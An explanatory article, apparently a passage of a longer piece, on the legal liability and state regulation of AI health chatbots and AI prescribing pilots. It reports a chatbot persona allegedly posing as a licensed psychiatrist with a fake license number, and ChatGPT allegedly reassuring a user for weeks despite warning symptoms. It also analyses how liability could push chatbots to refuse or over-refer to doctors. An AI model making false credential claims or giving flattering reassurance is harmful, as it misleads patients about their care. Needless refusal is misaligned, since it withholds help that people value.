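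Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed AB 1979, which comes closer to requiring that AI health advice go through a doctor. It requires licensed providers to use their own judgment when AI informs care, and bars AI from performing licensed clinical functions independently. How much the ban affects ChatGPT depends on whether advising someone about a headache counts as such a function. The law also treats companies that offer consumer "health care chatbots" as providers under California's medical confidentiality act, which may fill part of the privacy gap that HIPAA leaves.

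Pennsylvania is using its existing licensing law against Character Technologies, whose users talk to invented characters. In a complaint filed on May 1, 2026, the State Board of Medicine alleges that a character called Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London, gave a made-up Pennsylvania license number, and offered psychiatric assessments. The company replies that its disclaimers make clear that its characters are fictional. Legal 500 calls this the first such action by a state medical board and reports no ruling.

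This case is easier for a regulator than one against ChatGPT would be, because Emilie allegedly claimed to be licensed. But many states' definitions of practicing medicine also cover offering a diagnosis or recommending treatment, according to Legal 500. If a court judged chatbots by what they do, a truthful statement that the program isn't a doctor might not be enough.

Utah lets companies test AI prescribing under agreements that suspend parts of its licensing law. Doctronic has worked with the state on prescriptions for chronic conditions since late 2025. An independent review has found security weaknesses in Doctronic's chatbot. In March 2026, Utah signed a one-year agreement with Legion Health for refills of psychiatric drugs. On October 13, the state announced three more pilots, covering pelvic floor exercise plans, refills of long-term medicines for stable adults, and acne creams.

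In Nolla Health's acne pilot, physicians review every prescription at first and a sample of at least 10 percent in the final phase. To move to a new phase, the system must agree with the physicians 95 percent of the time and miss no "hard stops," which are presumably cases where it must not prescribe.

This design lets the company earn its way out of having a physician review every prescription. A doctor who reads one prescription in ten will miss about 90 percent of the bad ones, but she may discover that the system has a problem. If it wrote 20 bad prescriptions, the chance that a 10 percent sample included at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable safeguard for acne cream but a poor one for a drug that can kill with a single wrong dose.

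The test for moving on also has limits. Even 300 prescriptions without a missed hard stop would be compatible with a true miss rate of 1 percent, just as AMIE's 100 conversations without a stop don't rule out a real risk. Agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure too, because the doctors who edited AMIE's work sometimes made it worse.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Its agreements don't shield anyone from malpractice suits or change the standard of care, and federal law still applies. Nolla's acne system scores photographs of faces, and the FDA treats any image that software analyzes for a medical purpose as a medical image. The system is therefore probably a medical device under federal law.

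State laws may also change. Five states banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026, but according to the Petrie-Flom Center, a December 2025 presidential order authorized the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

### When no doctor stands in between

Doctors owe their patients a duty of care. To win a malpractice suit, a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell short of what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused her injury. Doctors carry insurance for such claims, so a patient who wins can usually collect.

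Drug makers also have a duty to warn about their products' dangers. For prescription drugs, most US courts apply the *learned intermediary doctrine*, under which the maker meets this duty by adequately warning the doctor. The doctor chooses the drug, knows the patient's history, and can explain the risks that matter to that patient. If the maker properly warned the doctor and the doctor ignored the warning, the patient has a claim against the doctor but probably none against the maker for failing to warn.

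The rule that a maker can warn the doctor instead of the patient depends on a doctor making the choice. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), a case about a contraceptive implant advertised directly to women, New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a maker that markets to patients can't always rely on having warned their doctors. The maker of a consumer chatbot has an even weaker claim to this defense, because there may be no doctor involved, and it would have to warn the patient.

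OpenAI does warn patients, but a general warning is much less useful than a drug label. A label can say that a medicine causes dizziness and that people with kidney disease shouldn't take it, but a chatbot's maker can't list its wrong answers in advance. The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to an answer that sends the woman with the headache to the hospital and one that tells her to lie down. Lawsuits over chatbots are therefore likely to depend more on how the company designed the product than on its warnings.

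The maker of a clinician tool is in a better position. It can argue, as a drug maker would, that a doctor made the decision, although courts would have to extend the doctrine to cover such software. Under the policy the AMA wants, the doctor could reply that she had no reason to doubt the tool. If a court accepted both arguments, an injured patient could have nobody to sue. According to Legal 500, companies that put a doctor in the process mainly for legal protection may not get it if the doctor's review is "nominal, delayed or incapable of changing the recommendation."

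### The claims against OpenAI

Winters' suit shows how lawyers are trying to apply existing law to a chatbot. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) lists his claims, which also include invasion of privacy. The last two columns below describe what such claims generally require and how a chatbot maker could answer them.

| Claim | What the patient has to show | Likely defense |
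|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The product had a defect that injured him, even if the company was careful | An answer is information, not a product |
| Negligence | The company didn't take reasonable care, and this injured him | It owed no medical duty, it warned him, and he chose to follow the advice |
| Practicing medicine without a license | The chatbot did what only licensed people may do | It gave general information and never claimed a license |
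| Unfair competition | The company did business in an unlawful, unfair or deceptive way | The service was lawful and its limits were disclosed |

Whether a chatbot's answer is a product may be the hardest of these questions. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. OpenAI could argue that the same reasoning applies to ChatGPT's advice.

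The comparison has weaknesses, because a publisher prints another person's work and knows nothing about the reader, while OpenAI's model writes the answer itself for one person, sometimes after reading that person's test results. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character Technologies proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Patients suing OpenAI have reason to attribute their injuries to product defects too. Winters could argue that the model was defective because it kept reassuring him for weeks, not because of any single false statement about dizziness.

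No court has tested that distinction in a final ruling. Five suits by families who blamed chatbots for harm to teenagers ended in settlements in January 2026, according to Legal 500. The families had complained that the chatbots had features that encouraged emotional dependency and didn't bring in a clinician when a child mentioned self-harm.

OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care helps the company against some claims more than others. If ChatGPT isn't a doctor, a court has less reason to hold it to a doctor's standard, and a patient who ignored the warning may share the blame. But the statement is no defense to a charge of unlicensed practice, because lacking a license is part of the offense. It may not help much against a claim of defective design either, because a product can be defective even if its label recommends using a professional instead.

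Winters has also asked the court to order stronger safeguards on health questions, the withdrawal of GPT-4o, and a halt to Health in ChatGPT until independent auditors find it safe. OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT the day after he sued. A court order could protect far more people than damages paid to one man, but a halt would also take the product away from people it helps. The judge would have to weigh these effects without good figures on how many people would be protected or lose that help.

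### Should malpractice law apply to chatbots?

Yang and colleagues propose extending malpractice liability to chatbot companies, which would avoid the argument about products. A court would ask whether the chatbot's answer was as good as a competent clinician's. The Congressional Research Service mentions the related idea of regulating generative AI more like a health care provider than a device.

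The worry is that companies would respond by refusing to answer. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company earns one cent from an answer and would pay $1 million if the answer led to a serious injury. Answering is worthwhile for the company only if

chance of having to pay < $0.01 / $1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

If the answer is worth $20 to the patient, and she also puts the cost of the injury at $1 million, she would want the answer as long as the chance of injury was below 1 in 50,000. When the risk falls between the company's threshold and hers, the company would do better to refuse, and its refusal would leave the patient worse off.

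This exaggerates the problem in two ways. A chatbot that refused most health questions would lose customers, so an answer is worth more to the company than the cent it earns directly. And malpractice law doesn't make doctors pay for every bad outcome. If the company likewise had to pay only for careless answers, it could reduce its risk by improving its answers instead of refusing to give them. Strict product liability, which Winters already claims, would put more pressure on companies to refuse.

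Excessive caution is probably a bigger danger than outright refusal. Patients hardly ever sue over a needless night in the emergency department, but a patient told to stay home with a bleed around the brain has a strong case. A company that feared malpractice suits could therefore protect itself by sending almost everyone to a doctor, and the CARE-Bench results suggest that an extra line of instructions can push a model that way. Chatbots in the Sichuan study were already much more cautious with medicines than with tests, even without a malpractice rule.

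A court would also have to decide when a chatbot's duty of care begins. Doctors generally owe this duty only to people they have accepted as patients. Wan's long exchange with ChatGPT looks much more like a doctor-patient relationship than a single question about a headache does.

A narrower duty might get most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. Companies could be liable when a chatbot helps someone stop a prescribed medicine without the prescriber's knowledge, or keeps reassuring someone who reports the same warning symptoms for weeks. Caution does little harm in the first situation, because the patient already has a prescriber and can usually continue the drug while she waits. Companies could face lighter liability for answers to single questions about urgency, perhaps with protection for those whose current model had passed an independent test like the one the FDA is considering. Such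 a rule would cover the advice that Wan's parents describe and give companies little reason to withhold warnings like the one that sent Bethany Crystal to the emergency room.
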